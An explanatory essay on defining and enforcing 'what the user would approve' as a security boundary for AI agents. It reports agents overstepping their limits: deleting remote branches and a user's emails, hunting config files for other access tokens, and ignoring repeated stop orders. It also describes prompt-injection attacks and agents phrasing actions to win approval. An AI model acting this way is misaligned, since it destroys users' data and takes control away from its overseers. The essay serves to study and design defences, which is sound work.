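# User intent as a security boundary for AI agents: defining what the user would approve and inferring it from few examples

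## What an agent is permitted to do and what its user wants

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by acting through software. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can also run commands, edit files, send email and make payments. To act, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and gives details such as which file to delete or whom to write to. The program around the model carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then picks its next step. People give agents access to their accounts so that work can go on without them, and that access usually allows much more than any single request requires. Treating user intent as a security boundary means limiting the agent to actions the user would approve, rather than allowing every action the software can carry out.

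Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour, in which what an agent was permitted to do differed from what its user wanted. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". In Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code, a branch is a line of work that a developer can change without affecting the main version. Developers keep some branches on their own machines and share others with colleagues through a remote server. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, wrote a text pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete those that matched.

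The credentials allowed the deletion because an agent of this kind typically works with the user's own login. The server checks whether that account may delete branches, and it may, because developers routinely delete branches they have finished with. The server has no record of what the user typed to the agent. But the user may have meant only the stale copies on their own laptop, and they didn't explain what counts as old. A remote branch can hold a colleague's unfinished work, and the server may have the only copy. Anthropic's reasons for stopping such a command are that the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user might have meant only local branches.

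### Permission and authorization

An agent's capability is what it has the skill and tools to do. Its permission is what the system technically lets it do. Its authorization is what the user has granted it authority to do, whether or not any software enforces the limit. In the branch case, the agent had the capability and permission to delete the remote branches, but it is unclear whether it had authorization.

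In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) treat authorization as delegation, in which the user hands over part of their own authority under stated conditions and within any policy their organisation sets. In their example, an assistant must write a report from a set of approved records, which it can process locally or send to an outside service. Both routes produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another company, and authority to read a document does not include authority to pass it on. Completing the task is therefore poor evidence that the agent stayed within its authority.

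The idea that authorization depends on someone's wishes predates language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a founding text of computer security from 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder defined a use of information as unauthorized if it went against the desire of the person who controls the information, and put the constraints enforced by the system second. They thought the biggest complication was that the "intruder" might be an otherwise legitimate user of the system, which describes an agent running on its user's login fairly well.

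The approval boundary separates the actions a user would approve in a given context from all other actions. An action outside it is overreach, whether or not it does harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) reports overreach in about a fifth of its test runs. The paper illustrates overreach with a user called Emily, who asks her agent to look through her work inbox and suggest messages to archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. When Emily checks, the deleted messages turn out to be promotions.

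Zhang and colleagues argue that this is a failure based on the law of agency, in which one person acts on another's behalf and under that person's control. An agent that exceeds its assigned scope breaches that relationship even when the outcome is fine, because the user loses trust and a sense of control, and in professional settings may have to answer for what the agent did. Losing some advertising may do little harm, but Emily learned that the mail was worthless only by going through it afterwards, which is the work she had hoped to hand over.

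### Four reasons an agent goes too far

Anthropic attributes dangerous actions by agents to four causes. One is overeager help, in which the agent understands the user's goal but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. One agent in the log hit a login error and, instead of asking the user, searched configuration files for other access tokens. Another cause is an honest mistake about how far an action reaches, as when an agent takes a shared resource for a test copy or somebody else's branch for its own. A similar mistake could easily have happened when a user told an agent on a shared computing cluster to "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the closest matching name and tried to delete it, with no assurance that it belonged to that user.

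The third cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or other content that the agent reads. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a reported attack in which text in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. Finally, the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. When Anthropic described its list, it wrote that it did not see such misalignment in practice, though it tests for it in every model it releases.

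Overeager help is the hardest of these to spot because every step serves the user's request. Anthropic notes that there is no hostile reasoning to find, only sensible problem-solving that goes further than the user had in mind. A reviewer who asks only whether an action helps with the task will therefore miss it. By contrast, a scanner can look for the foreign text of a planted instruction, an engineer can check a mistaken belief about who owns a branch against the server's records, and an agent with its own goal will sooner or later do something the task gives it no reason to do.

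In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents the same casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were junk, two belonged to the project, and the fifth, named ".env.old", looked like a leftover but held the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A cautious agent would have removed the junk and asked about the rest. Three of the four agents deleted the credentials. All three would have passed a test that checked only whether the junk was gone. Qu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to users rarely listing what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer the scope of a request from its context.

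The four causes can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic counts the deletion of remote branches among its overeager cases, but also attributes it to a "misinterpreted instruction", which sounds more like a mistake. This matters less than it might seem for drawing a boundary, because Anthropic's remedy for all four is to block the action, and we can ask whether the user would have approved without knowing why the agent acted.

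### An instruction that disappeared

The user in the branch case had not stated the limit, but in February 2026 an agent crossed a limit that its user had stated plainly. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had been trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that manages email and calendars. On 23 February she described on X what happened when she let it work on her main inbox. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, reproduced the posts with a description of her screenshot.

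Yue had asked the agent to check the inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting mail in bulk. One command carried the note "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue, who was following on her phone, asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capital letters. The agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the computer that hosted it and shut down its processes. It had deleted hundreds of emails by then, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

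Yue attributed this to compaction. A language model can process only so much text at once, so when a long session fills that space, the agent's software replaces earlier material with a condensed version. She said the same workflow had worked well for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the condensed version left out her instruction. She called it a "rookie mistake". Ahmed (2026) repeated the phrase in a Fortune column, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, and added that if a director of safety research has this trouble, other users can hardly expect to do better.

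Compaction explains why the original instruction vanished, but not why three fresh orders to stop had no effect. Yue also said she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's configuration files and that she might have missed one.

The limit existed only as a sentence in the conversation, and the mail account allowed deletion the whole time. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, takes the incident to show that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary, and that a person may intervene too late once an agent is running by itself. Afterwards the agent apologised and, as Windows Central reports, recorded a hard rule in its memory to show the plan, get explicit approval, and then execute. A rule in memory may outlast compaction, but it still works only if the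 model follows it, and the agent keeps the same access to the mail.

### Why permissions set in advance fall short

Computer security's standard answer to excess access is the principle of least privilege, one of the design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *least privilege* in its glossary as restricting the access of users, and of processes acting for them, to the minimum their assigned tasks require. An agent is a process acting for a user, so the principle applies to it.

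Organisations have applied the principle of least privilege to jobs more than to tasks. Under role-based access control, which David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised in 1992, an administrator attaches permissions to roles and then assigns people to the roles. Saltzer and Schroeder's example of an airline already worked this way. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings, while a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for a flight. Roles appeal to organisations because they reduce costs. NIST's *Role Based Access Control* explains that administrators previously tended to list permissions separately for each user on each system, which was expensive and prone to error. By 2010, most users in enterprises of 500 or more people were working under role-based control.

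A role grants every permission its holder might need, so on any given day it grants more than the holder needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used 1% of their permissions. They suggest that excess permissions persist because the people who hold them mostly never use them. Non-use is a weak safeguard with an agent, which chooses its own way to reach a goal. They also cite a test in which six of eleven agents chose a more powerful tool than the job required in over 30% of cases.

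A coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site that hosts code, illustrates the problem. One common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. If the user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools in that repository. A narrower token would be enough for this task, but the user may next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and then to work in a different repository. The narrower token would block those later requests, and a token that allowed all three tasks would give the assistant far more access than any one of them needs.

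*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software could issue new permissions for every task. Enterprises settled for role-based access, the paper says, because nobody could reissue a person's access for each piece of work. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can compute the permissions when the task is assigned, and the agent cannot misuse a credential it never received. This protection is a strength of the approach because it holds however capable or evasive the agent is.

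A task is often only half formed when the user assigns it. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may discover a resource, or switch to a different tool, only after it has seen intermediate results. Agents can also find new tools while they run. Many connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard under which the agent's software requests a list of tools from a server and then calls them, so even the possible actions may be unknown at the start. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) conclude in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that no scheme fixed entirely in advance can be a complete solution. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder had similarly found it fairly easy to design a system that expresses a fixed intention about access, but much harder once running programs could request changes to it.

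A deeper problem is that least privilege gives an agent the minimum permissions its task requires, so whoever sets those permissions must first know what the task is. In the branch case, the least privilege for "clean up old branches" would have to include permission to delete branches. Limiting that permission to local branches would have prevented the damage, but only someone who knew that the user meant local branches could have set that limit. Wang and colleagues make the same observation about an instruction to delete all the temporary files in a project folder. Whether that is safe depends on how the user has organised the project and works with it, which a list of forbidden operations cannot capture. They reduce the problem to judging whether an action fits the user's intent.

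That judgement involves two questions. The first is how to define the boundary, since "what the user would approve" can mean several things and a rule enforced by software must use one of them. The second is how to infer the boundary from the little evidence a user supplies. In the branch case, that evidence was a four-word request. An agent that has worked for the same person before may also have a record of a few actions that person allowed or refused, most of them unlike the one it is about to take.

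## Choosing what "the user would approve" means

Emily asked her agent only for suggestions, but it deleted promotions from her inbox. She could disapprove because her request didn't permit any deletions, or approve because she might have deleted those messages herself. An engineer who builds a permission checker, the component that allows or blocks each tool call, has to decide which of these answers counts.

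"What the user would approve" could mean at least six things. An action might qualify if the literal words of the request cover it, if the user would say yes when asked now, or if the user would say yes knowing all the facts. It might also depend on how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand the request, on what the task requires, or on whether the action does harm.

Four cases show where these definitions differ. The first two come from a simulated day that Yan wrote for a study of permission systems, in which an agent handles a person's mail and a trip to the airport. In the first, the agent phones the airport to confirm the flight, although nobody asked for a call. In the second, it books the ride to the airport, as the task requires, but the user would have liked it to check before paying. The third adapts an example that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates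 Its Model Spec* from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. A user orders the agent to send an angry email and would regret it on reflection. The fourth is Emily's inbox, assuming she looked through the deleted messages and agreed with every choice.

In the table, "inside" means inside the approval boundary.

| What counts as approval | Airport call | Angry email | Airport ride | Emily's inbox |
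|---|---|---|---|---|
| The literal words cover it | outside | inside | inside | outside |
| The user would say yes now | inside | inside | inside | outside |
| The user would say yes if fully informed | inside | outside | inside | inside |
| A reasonable agent would read the request that way | unclear | inside | inside | outside |
| The task requires it | outside | inside | inside | outside |
| It does no harm | inside | outside | inside | inside |

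### The words of the request and the needs of the task

A user's literal words are on record, so nobody has to guess what Emily typed. But they often permit more than the user intended. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "read the file and follow its instructions", which, taken literally, approves whatever an attacker has put in the file. In an example from the April edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files, which fits the words but is almost certainly not what the user meant. Literal words can also omit permissions that a task requires. An agent booking a car has to tell the driver where to come, but few users would think to write that it may give out their address.

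A definition based on what the task requires covers those missing steps. Yan used it to sort the 18 actions of the simulated day, counting 11 as required by the stated goals and the other seven as overreach. In one of the seven, the agent read the user's recent bank transactions to help with the trip budget. It changed nothing and shared nothing, but the task did not require that data.

This works well when a researcher has written out the goals and checked each action against them beforehand. In ordinary use, there are usually several ways to do a job, none strictly required. An engineer could define "required" to include any method that finishes the job, but that definition would allow the outside service in Zhou and Zhang's example of the report.

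A rule against harm would be simpler, and most tests of agent safety do look at consequences, but such a rule would allow harmless actions that the user never asked for. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that adds a reaction to its user's own pull request, which is a proposal to merge new code into a project. The rule could also stop an agent from sending the angry email, because sending it may well hurt the user, even though the user is entitled to send it.

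If a developer made harm the only test, it would also have to decide what is good for everyone. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own. It says that if models used the company's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

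### The answer now and the answer on reflection

One advantage of defining approval as the answer a user would give if the agent asked now is that someone can find out that answer by asking. Yan asked participants whether to allow the airport call under three different permission systems, and between 84% and 100% of those who saw the question allowed it, even though the task did not require the call.

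Other answers were less stable. Of the participants who had to rule on every action individually, 35% let the agent read their private messages. Among those who had set standing rules in advance and chosen "ask" for private data, 74% did. Some of that gap must come from selection, since people who had chosen "never" did not see the question, and Yan treats the comparison cautiously for that reason. Even so, anyone who adopts this definition has to specify when the question is asked, how it is worded, and how many questions come before it, because people who face many prompts may approve by habit.

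Emily's answer would change within minutes. She would presumably want to see the list first, but after checking the messages she has no objection. Defining approval as the answer she would give with full information removes that instability in principle, but nobody can observe that answer. Wang and colleagues argue that some decisions depend on facts about the user that the request doesn't contain, such as their tolerance for risk, and that even a perfect model cannot supply this missing information.

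The fully informed answer also gives an agent a reason to overrule its user. An agent confident in its prediction could refuse to send the angry email, or could delete Emily's messages because it expects her to come to agree. In the Model Spec of October 2026, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI rejects this approach because a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgment in place of the user's. OpenAI also rejects two simpler alternatives, taking instructions only literally and aiming at immediate approval, because they fail in cases users did not foresee.

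OpenAI's answer is to let the prediction affect what the model raises with the user. If the user might regret the email, the model can point that out and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its forecast as "a decision the user has already made". Applied to a security boundary, this means an agent has reason to pause before an ordered action that it expects the user to regret, but may not take an action the user did not order just because it expects the user to be grateful. An agent that thinks Emily would agree to delete the promotions has a good reason to put them on the list of suggestions she asked for.

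### Approval as the thing to maximise

In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed building a whole agent around predicted approval. An approval-directed agent estimates the rating a human overseer would give each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Christiano contrasted this with a goal-directed agent, which picks whichever action best brings about some outcome. If its goal is badly specified, a goal-directed agent may carry out a clever plan that its overseer would hate, whereas an approval-directed agent drops the plan because the overseer would rate it low. An approval-directed agent avoids deceiving the overseer or resisting shutdown for the same reason, so the designer doesn't need a separate rule against each.

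The standard objection is that an agent can win approval by making an action look better than it is. For example, "Removed stale branches" sounds better than "deleted branches from the shared server, some of which may have had no other copy", though both could describe the same command. An overseer rates an action as they understand it, so an agent searching for the highest rating will favour actions whose faults are hard to see, and a more capable agent is better at finding such actions.

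Christiano replied first that the rating in the definition is the one the overseer would give after long thought, before the action has had any effect. The agent therefore gains nothing from actions that would make the overseer more lenient later, and a thoughtful overseer who noticed a slanted description would give a lower rating. His second reply was that weaker agents the overseer already trusts can help examine what a stronger agent proposes, and the overseer can repeat this as the agents improve.

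The first reply is a better defense of the definition than of real systems. Developers train models on the ratings people actually give, often quickly, and a model trained on quick ratings learns to predict quick ratings. The second reply works only if the weaker helpers catch faults that the stronger agent's proposal conceals, which is hardest when the agent is much more capable than they are.

A boundary is somewhat less exposed than Christiano's agent, because a permission checker only checks whether R(a) clears some threshold, and making an action look better than that has no benefit. An agent could still learn to phrase its requests to clear the threshold. One practical defence is to stop the agent from writing the description of the action. Yan gave all participants the same plain account of each action, with the data, recipient or amount involved and no recommendation to approve.

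### What a reasonable agent would understand

Lawyers have dealt with the same problem in human assistants, brokers and employees. The standard American summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). Under its rule on actual authority, an agent is authorized to act if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants it to act that way. This authority covers acts the principal has named or implied, and acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives.

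If the agent knows what the user means by a phrase, that meaning governs, however odd it would seem to others. Otherwise the agent must read the phrase as a reasonable person in its position and circumstances would. Suppose a coding agent knows that its user says "branches" to mean the copies on the laptop. An instruction about "branches" then gives it no authority over the remote ones. An agent new to the job has only the context to go on, and a reasonable person in its place would probably notice that colleagues use the remote server and ask which branches the user means.

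Under the same rule, approval in hindsight doesn't show that the agent had authority, because authority depends on what the agent could reasonably believe when it acted. Later approval falls under a separate legal doctrine, ratification. A principal who learns of an unauthorized act may adopt it, which gives the act the same legal effect as if the agent had had authority. A principal who did not know the material facts might not be bound by that adoption. So Emily's agreement could ratify the deletion of her mail without showing that the agent had authority to delete it. For software that learns from a user's reactions, her "that's fine" is good evidence about those messages but much weaker evidence that the agent may delete mail next week without asking.

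The airport call is still uncertain under this rule because "incidental" can be read broadly or narrowly. Zhang and colleagues give a clearer example. A user asks an agent to diagnose a code error and consult an online forum, and the agent posts a reply from the user's account that includes sensitive code. Reading the forum is part of consulting it, but few people would take the instruction to cover publishing under the user's name. A call to confirm a flight is closer to what a human assistant would do unprompted. It would seem less incidental if the agent had to give the airline's staff private details or pay for the call.

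Under the Restatement's own commentary, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it, not an agent in the legal sense, so the rule supplies a test of conduct but does not decide who is liable for a mistake. The test also relies on shared custom. Courts can draw on long experience of what brokers normally do, but there is far less experience with software that cleans up repositories, so two competent reviewers may well disagree about what a reasonable coding agent would assume. Still, of the six definitions, this one makes the best use of context and of what the agent knows about its user, and an agent can apply it before it acts.

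### Authorized, but ask first

All six definitions put the airport ride inside the boundary, but the user would object if the agent paid for it without asking. Yan handles this by separating two standards. Task authorization concerns whether the assigned task required the action or the action went beyond it. Personal preference concerns whether the user wants the agent to do that kind of thing automatically, ask first, or never do it.

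What the task requires can differ from what the user would approve, in either direction. The task required the ride, but a user may still want to be asked before the agent pays for it. Of the 35 participants who wrote standing rules, 31 chose "ask" for spending money, even though some of the spending that day was part of the assigned task. Most participants were also happy with the airport call, which the task did not require.

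The definitions don't capture this preference because they only classify actions as approved or not, and the preference is about who decides. One fix is to treat "pay for the ride" and "pay for the ride after checking with the user" as different actions and put only the second inside the boundary. A checker then has to take into account what happened before the payment as well as what the payment was for.

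Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, build this kind of sequence into software. Their example is the request "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve". The system first grants authority to read and summarise, and grants authority to delete only after the user has picked a record and confirmed the deletion. A single grant for the whole request would let the agent delete records while it was still searching.

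### Four senses of intent, and whose intent it is

Zhu and Wang also separate four things that people call "intent". Expressed intent is the request as the user stated it. Inferred intent is what the software takes the request to mean. Authorized intent is the part of that interpretation which existing policy allows. The fourth, which they call an intent certificate, is the written record the system consults when the agent tries to act. They tie all four to the content of the request because no program can inspect what the user had in mind.

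Suppose a user writes, "Show me this period's records and summarize any anomalies." That sentence is the expressed intent. The software infers that the user wants it to read and summarise the current period's records. Policy may then exclude some of them, for example if the agent may only see recent dates. The intent record lists reading and summarising as the permitted actions, names the period, and rules out exporting or changing anything. An agent that tries to export the records fails the check, even if the user's account has permission to export.

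Each step can introduce a mistake. The user may leave something out, the software may misread what the user did say, and the record may be broader than the software's interpretation. In this scheme, a misread request can also count as "authorized" because policy allows it, even though the user never granted that authority.

Zhu and Wang limit the damage by allowing intent to narrow permissions but never widen them. They write this rule as P_session(u) ⪯ P_static(a), which means that the policy for a session with request u is no more permissive than the fixed policy for application a. The rule holds no matter how badly the software misreads the request. It does not guarantee that the agent stays within the request, because a record can be much too broad and still fit inside the account's permissions. Whether the agent does so depends on how accurately the software infers intent.

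They hold that only the user's own authenticated message can authorize an action. Attachments, web pages, tool results and the agent's long-term memory may help with planning but cannot authorize anything. This protects against planted text, but it makes Emily repeat herself. Even if she has agreed to delete promotions 20 times, the record of those decisions does not by itself authorize the next deletion.

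OpenAI gives past context a larger role. A new part of its Model Spec covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz reads the same pages as also warning models not to generalise too far from context or let it override the details of a request. The two positions are compatible if the agent uses past decisions to interpret a request but not to gain new powers. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because interpretation alone can expand "tidy my inbox" to include deleting emails.

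At work, the user's approval may not be enough. *Governing AI Agent Behavior* (Copty, Haiby and Hen, 2026), written for Microsoft's security community, puts the organisation's policies first, then the role the organisation has given the agent, then the purpose the developer built it for, and finally the user's request. In its example, an agent that a developer built to sort email must not delete messages without explicit authorization, even if the user tells it to. Under such a scheme, the user can forbid an action but cannot authorize one alone.

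### The standards developers give their models

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document on how their models should behave. Anthropic's main statement is *Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), published in January 2026. It says the model should read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one would be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want new arguments, so rewriting the content would be too liberal.

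Their programming example is directly relevant to overreach. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. If Claude disagrees with how the user wants the bug fixed, it may object but should then do it the user's way. They also compare Claude to a conscientious professional, who stays within what others have asked for and authorized. The Decoder quotes a related line, that Claude should treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them".

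The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* already required a model working autonomously to act only within a scope agreed with the user or developer, including which side effects were acceptable and when to stop for approval. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values and called faithfulness to human intent the foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI made the change because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

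The revised text has more on following both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. By Mowshowitz's account, a model facing an ambiguous request should try to satisfy each plausible reading. It should check with the user if they might not endorse the request on reflection, or if it has found an opportunity they might want. It must not get around a restriction by handing the work to another agent.

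The principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects used to be at the root level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override. It is now at the user level, so a user can set it aside by saying so. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although in Claude Opus's assessment it made no practical difference. The change fits a boundary based on approval, since a user who accepts a side effect in plain words has approved it. A new root-level rule requires models to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test or simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs otherwise.

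The two companies would mostly agree on the four cases. Under either document, the agent should suggest the airport call and leave the decision to the user. It should voice any doubt about the angry email and then respect the user's choice, and it should delete nothing from Emily's inbox. The answer for the ride depends on what the user has said about spending.

They differ more in form. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as about character and virtue. Explicit rules with levels of override are easier to check, because a reviewer can look for the sentence in which the user set a default aside. Character and judgment may carry over better to situations nobody listed, but reviewers will find it harder to agree whether the model got it right. OpenAI's approach has this difficulty too. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have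 obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases.

Both documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). A developer can train and grade a model against such a text, but the text itself does not block tool calls.

### Which definition for which use

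Literal readings work well for prohibitions. If a user writes "don't delete anything", software can enforce that without much interpretation, and taking it too literally usually leads to nothing worse than asking the user an unnecessary question. But the literal words are a poor guide to what the agent may do. To decide that, a permission checker needs the reasonable reading from agency law, adjusted for what this user is known to mean.

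Researchers who want to learn one person's boundary have to use the answers that person gives when asked, because they can't collect any others. They should record the time and wording of each question with its answer. Predicting the answer the person would give if fully informed is useful for deciding when to interrupt, as long as the agent treats the prediction as a reason to ask. Test designers do better to define approval by what the task requires, or by a written list of excluded acts, because different graders can apply either standard consistently. One benchmark already scores authorization separately from harm. A checker should still consider harm, because the worse a mistake would be, the higher its confidence should be before it allows an action.

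A checker can combine several of these definitions. It would allow an action if a reasonable reading of the request covers it and no stated limit or higher policy forbids it. It would stop to ask when the user has asked to be consulted or would probably regret the result. Under this rule, the agent would confirm the price before booking the ride and offer to call the airport. It would ask once whether to send the angry email, and send it if the user insisted. It would give Emily her list and leave all the messages in the inbox.

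## Writing the boundary in a form that can be checked

A permission checker needs defined inputs, a defined output and a procedure that leads from one to the other, which the rule "allow it if a reasonable reading of the request covers it" does not provide. The simplest formal version of the approval boundary is a set, A(c), containing the actions the user would approve when the agent is working in context c. An action a is overreach when it lies outside this set, written a ∉ A(c).

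An engineer can build a decision function D(c, a) without a complete list of A(c), which nobody can provide. The function takes a context and a proposed action and returns allow, ask or deny. Allowing an action outside A(c) is a missed overreach, and denying an action inside A(c) is a false block. Asking avoids both errors when the user answers well, but it interrupts them. D should return ask for the airport ride, because the user wants to confirm it.

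*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a decision function of this kind in a program that runs agents on a user's own machine. Each rule sets conditions on the tool's name, its arguments and the state of the program, and applies only if all three hold. The program first refuses actions that are never acceptable, then applies any restrictions on the current run, then goes through the general rules in order and stops at the first match. A broad rule allowing all Git commands therefore cannot override a restriction on the current run, but it can override a narrower rule further down the list. If no rule matches, a known tool runs unless someone has marked it as needing confirmation.

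*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It describes a checker that sits between agents and their tools and denies anything the user has not expressly granted. If somebody forgets to write a rule, Mandato is therefore more likely to block something the user wanted, while Agentao is more likely to miss an overreach.

### What the context has to contain

The same command can fall on either side of the boundary. In Zhu and Wang's example of the duplicate records, deleting a record is overreach until the user has picked it, and authorized after that. A checker that looks only at the command must therefore get one of the two cases wrong.

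Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the context at step t as six items:

C_t = (p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t, E_t, S_auth,t, G)

Here p is the user's request, and Tr_{t−1} is the record of actions and results so far. M_t is the memory the agent keeps between sessions, and E_t is the state of the outside world, such as which branches exist. S_auth,t is the set of sources whose identity the system has verified, such as the logged-in user. G records which sources may access or pass information to which others.

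An action is secure in that context if it has four properties, which they illustrate with an assistant that finds recipes and orders ingredients. Task alignment means the request is permissible and the run as a whole has kept to it. This fails if the assistant starts browsing cookware and adds a skillet to the cart because the recipe recommends one. Action alignment means the individual action serves the request, which rules out reading the user's medical records to suggest a dinner. Source authorization means the instructions behind the action come from a verified source, so the assistant may not follow text on a recipe website when deciding which of the user's cards to charge. Data isolation means information goes only where G permits, so the assistant may not mention one user's grocery budget to another.

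No log directly contains everything needed to check these properties. Siu and colleagues therefore assume five oracles, which are functions that return the right answer by definition, with no account of how. H_p extracts the objective o₀ from the request. H_Tr returns 1 if the run so far serves that objective, and H_a returns 1 if the next action does. I identifies which inputs acted as instructions for the action, and L identifies where each input came from. With O for the set of objectives the agent may pursue at all, an action is secure when all of these hold:

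- **Task alignment:** o₀ ∈ O and H_Tr(Tr_{t−1}, o₀) = 1.
- **Action alignment:** H_a(a_t, Tr_{t−1}, o₀) = 1.
- **Source authorization:** every source of the instructions is in S_auth,t, or H_a(a_t, Tr_{t−1}, o₀) = 1.
- **Data isolation:** G permits each flow of data from its source to its destination.

As written, the condition on sources rules out no further actions. Action alignment already requires H_a = 1, so any action that satisfies it also satisfies the "or" in the next line. The exception is meant to let a user tell the agent to follow a recipe and have it obey the website's baking instructions. But it also lets the website choose the card, because paying with that card serves the order, and Siu and colleagues present that case as a violation. One repair would be to limit the exception to choices the user has left to the source. A person who says "follow this recipe" has left the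 oven temperature to the website, but not the choice of card.

### Whether the oracles assume the answer

For the branch request, H_a has to indicate whether deleting remote branches serves "clean up old branches", which is the question the checker was supposed to answer. A critic could fairly object that the framework defines a secure action as one an all-knowing judge would approve.

Siu and colleagues reply that cryptographers work the same way, describing an imaginary trusted party that performs a task perfectly and then judging real protocols by how closely they match it. The oracles likewise specify what any real defence has to approximate, which makes it possible to identify defences that leave out part of the job. For instance, a filter that scans incoming text for suspicious phrases does not try to determine which input caused an action.

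Siu and colleagues support this with results from AgentDojo, a test of agents under prompt injection. Two defences that they class as approximating H_a cut the success of targeted attacks by 86% and 88%, while defences that approximate only I or L cut it by at most 28%. The classification favours their argument and is somewhat inconsistent, because one of the two strong defences is an injection detector, and elsewhere in the paper they class input scanners as source authorization. That detector also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

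The reply works better for attacks than for overeager help. Dividing the problem into parts helps against planted text because ordinary software can at least record where each piece of text entered. When an agent is merely overeager, the instructions come from the user and often no data goes anywhere it shouldn't, so nearly everything depends on H_p and H_a.

The definition of H_a is also too permissive for this purpose. It returns 1 if the action contributes to the objective, and an overeager action usually does. Siu and colleagues apply a stricter standard in their examples. They score recording conversation in the kitchen 0, even though it might reveal useful ingredients, because a request for recipes does not authorize recording. The approval boundary needs that stricter standard, under which H_a returns 1 only if a reasonable agent would take the request to cover the action. This gives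 engineers a precise target, but they still need a way to compute it.

### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect H_a would not let a checker enforce every policy. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and can only stop it. The policy must apply to each run of the program separately, and any violation must happen at a definite step, after which nothing the program does can bring the run back into compliance. Computer scientists call such policies safety properties.

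"Never take an action outside A(c)" is a safety property, because once a run contains such an action, nothing later in the run can undo the violation. "Restore the backup eventually" is not a safety property, because the agent could always still comply later. Neither is "Delete only what the user will come to accept", because the user might still come to accept any deletion. A monitor can therefore enforce approval only as it stands when the agent acts, which is also when authority is assessed under agency law.

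Racioppi lets a user approve a blocked action afterwards by adding a signed entry to the log, without erasing the original refusal.

Secrecy is harder to enforce. Whether an agent leaked a secret can depend on what it would have done if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only one run. Engineers usually substitute a stricter rule, such as never sending data marked private to an outside service. A monitor can enforce that rule, but the rule will block some harmless messages.

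Harmless steps can also add up to overreach. In an example from Siu and colleagues, an agent copies a sensitive file into a repository and later opens the whole repository to every user of the computer. Each step may serve the task, but together they expose the file. Or suppose the user approves deleting a copy of a branch as long as another copy survives. The agent deletes the laptop copy because the server has one, then deletes the server copy because its notes from ten minutes earlier list one on the laptop.

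Schneider's result does not rule out catching this loss, because it happens at a definite step. But the checker has to update its record of the system's state after every action, and someone must have thought to include the number of copies in that record. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that H_a does not model how changes build up, and that their framework does not fully formalise such combinations.

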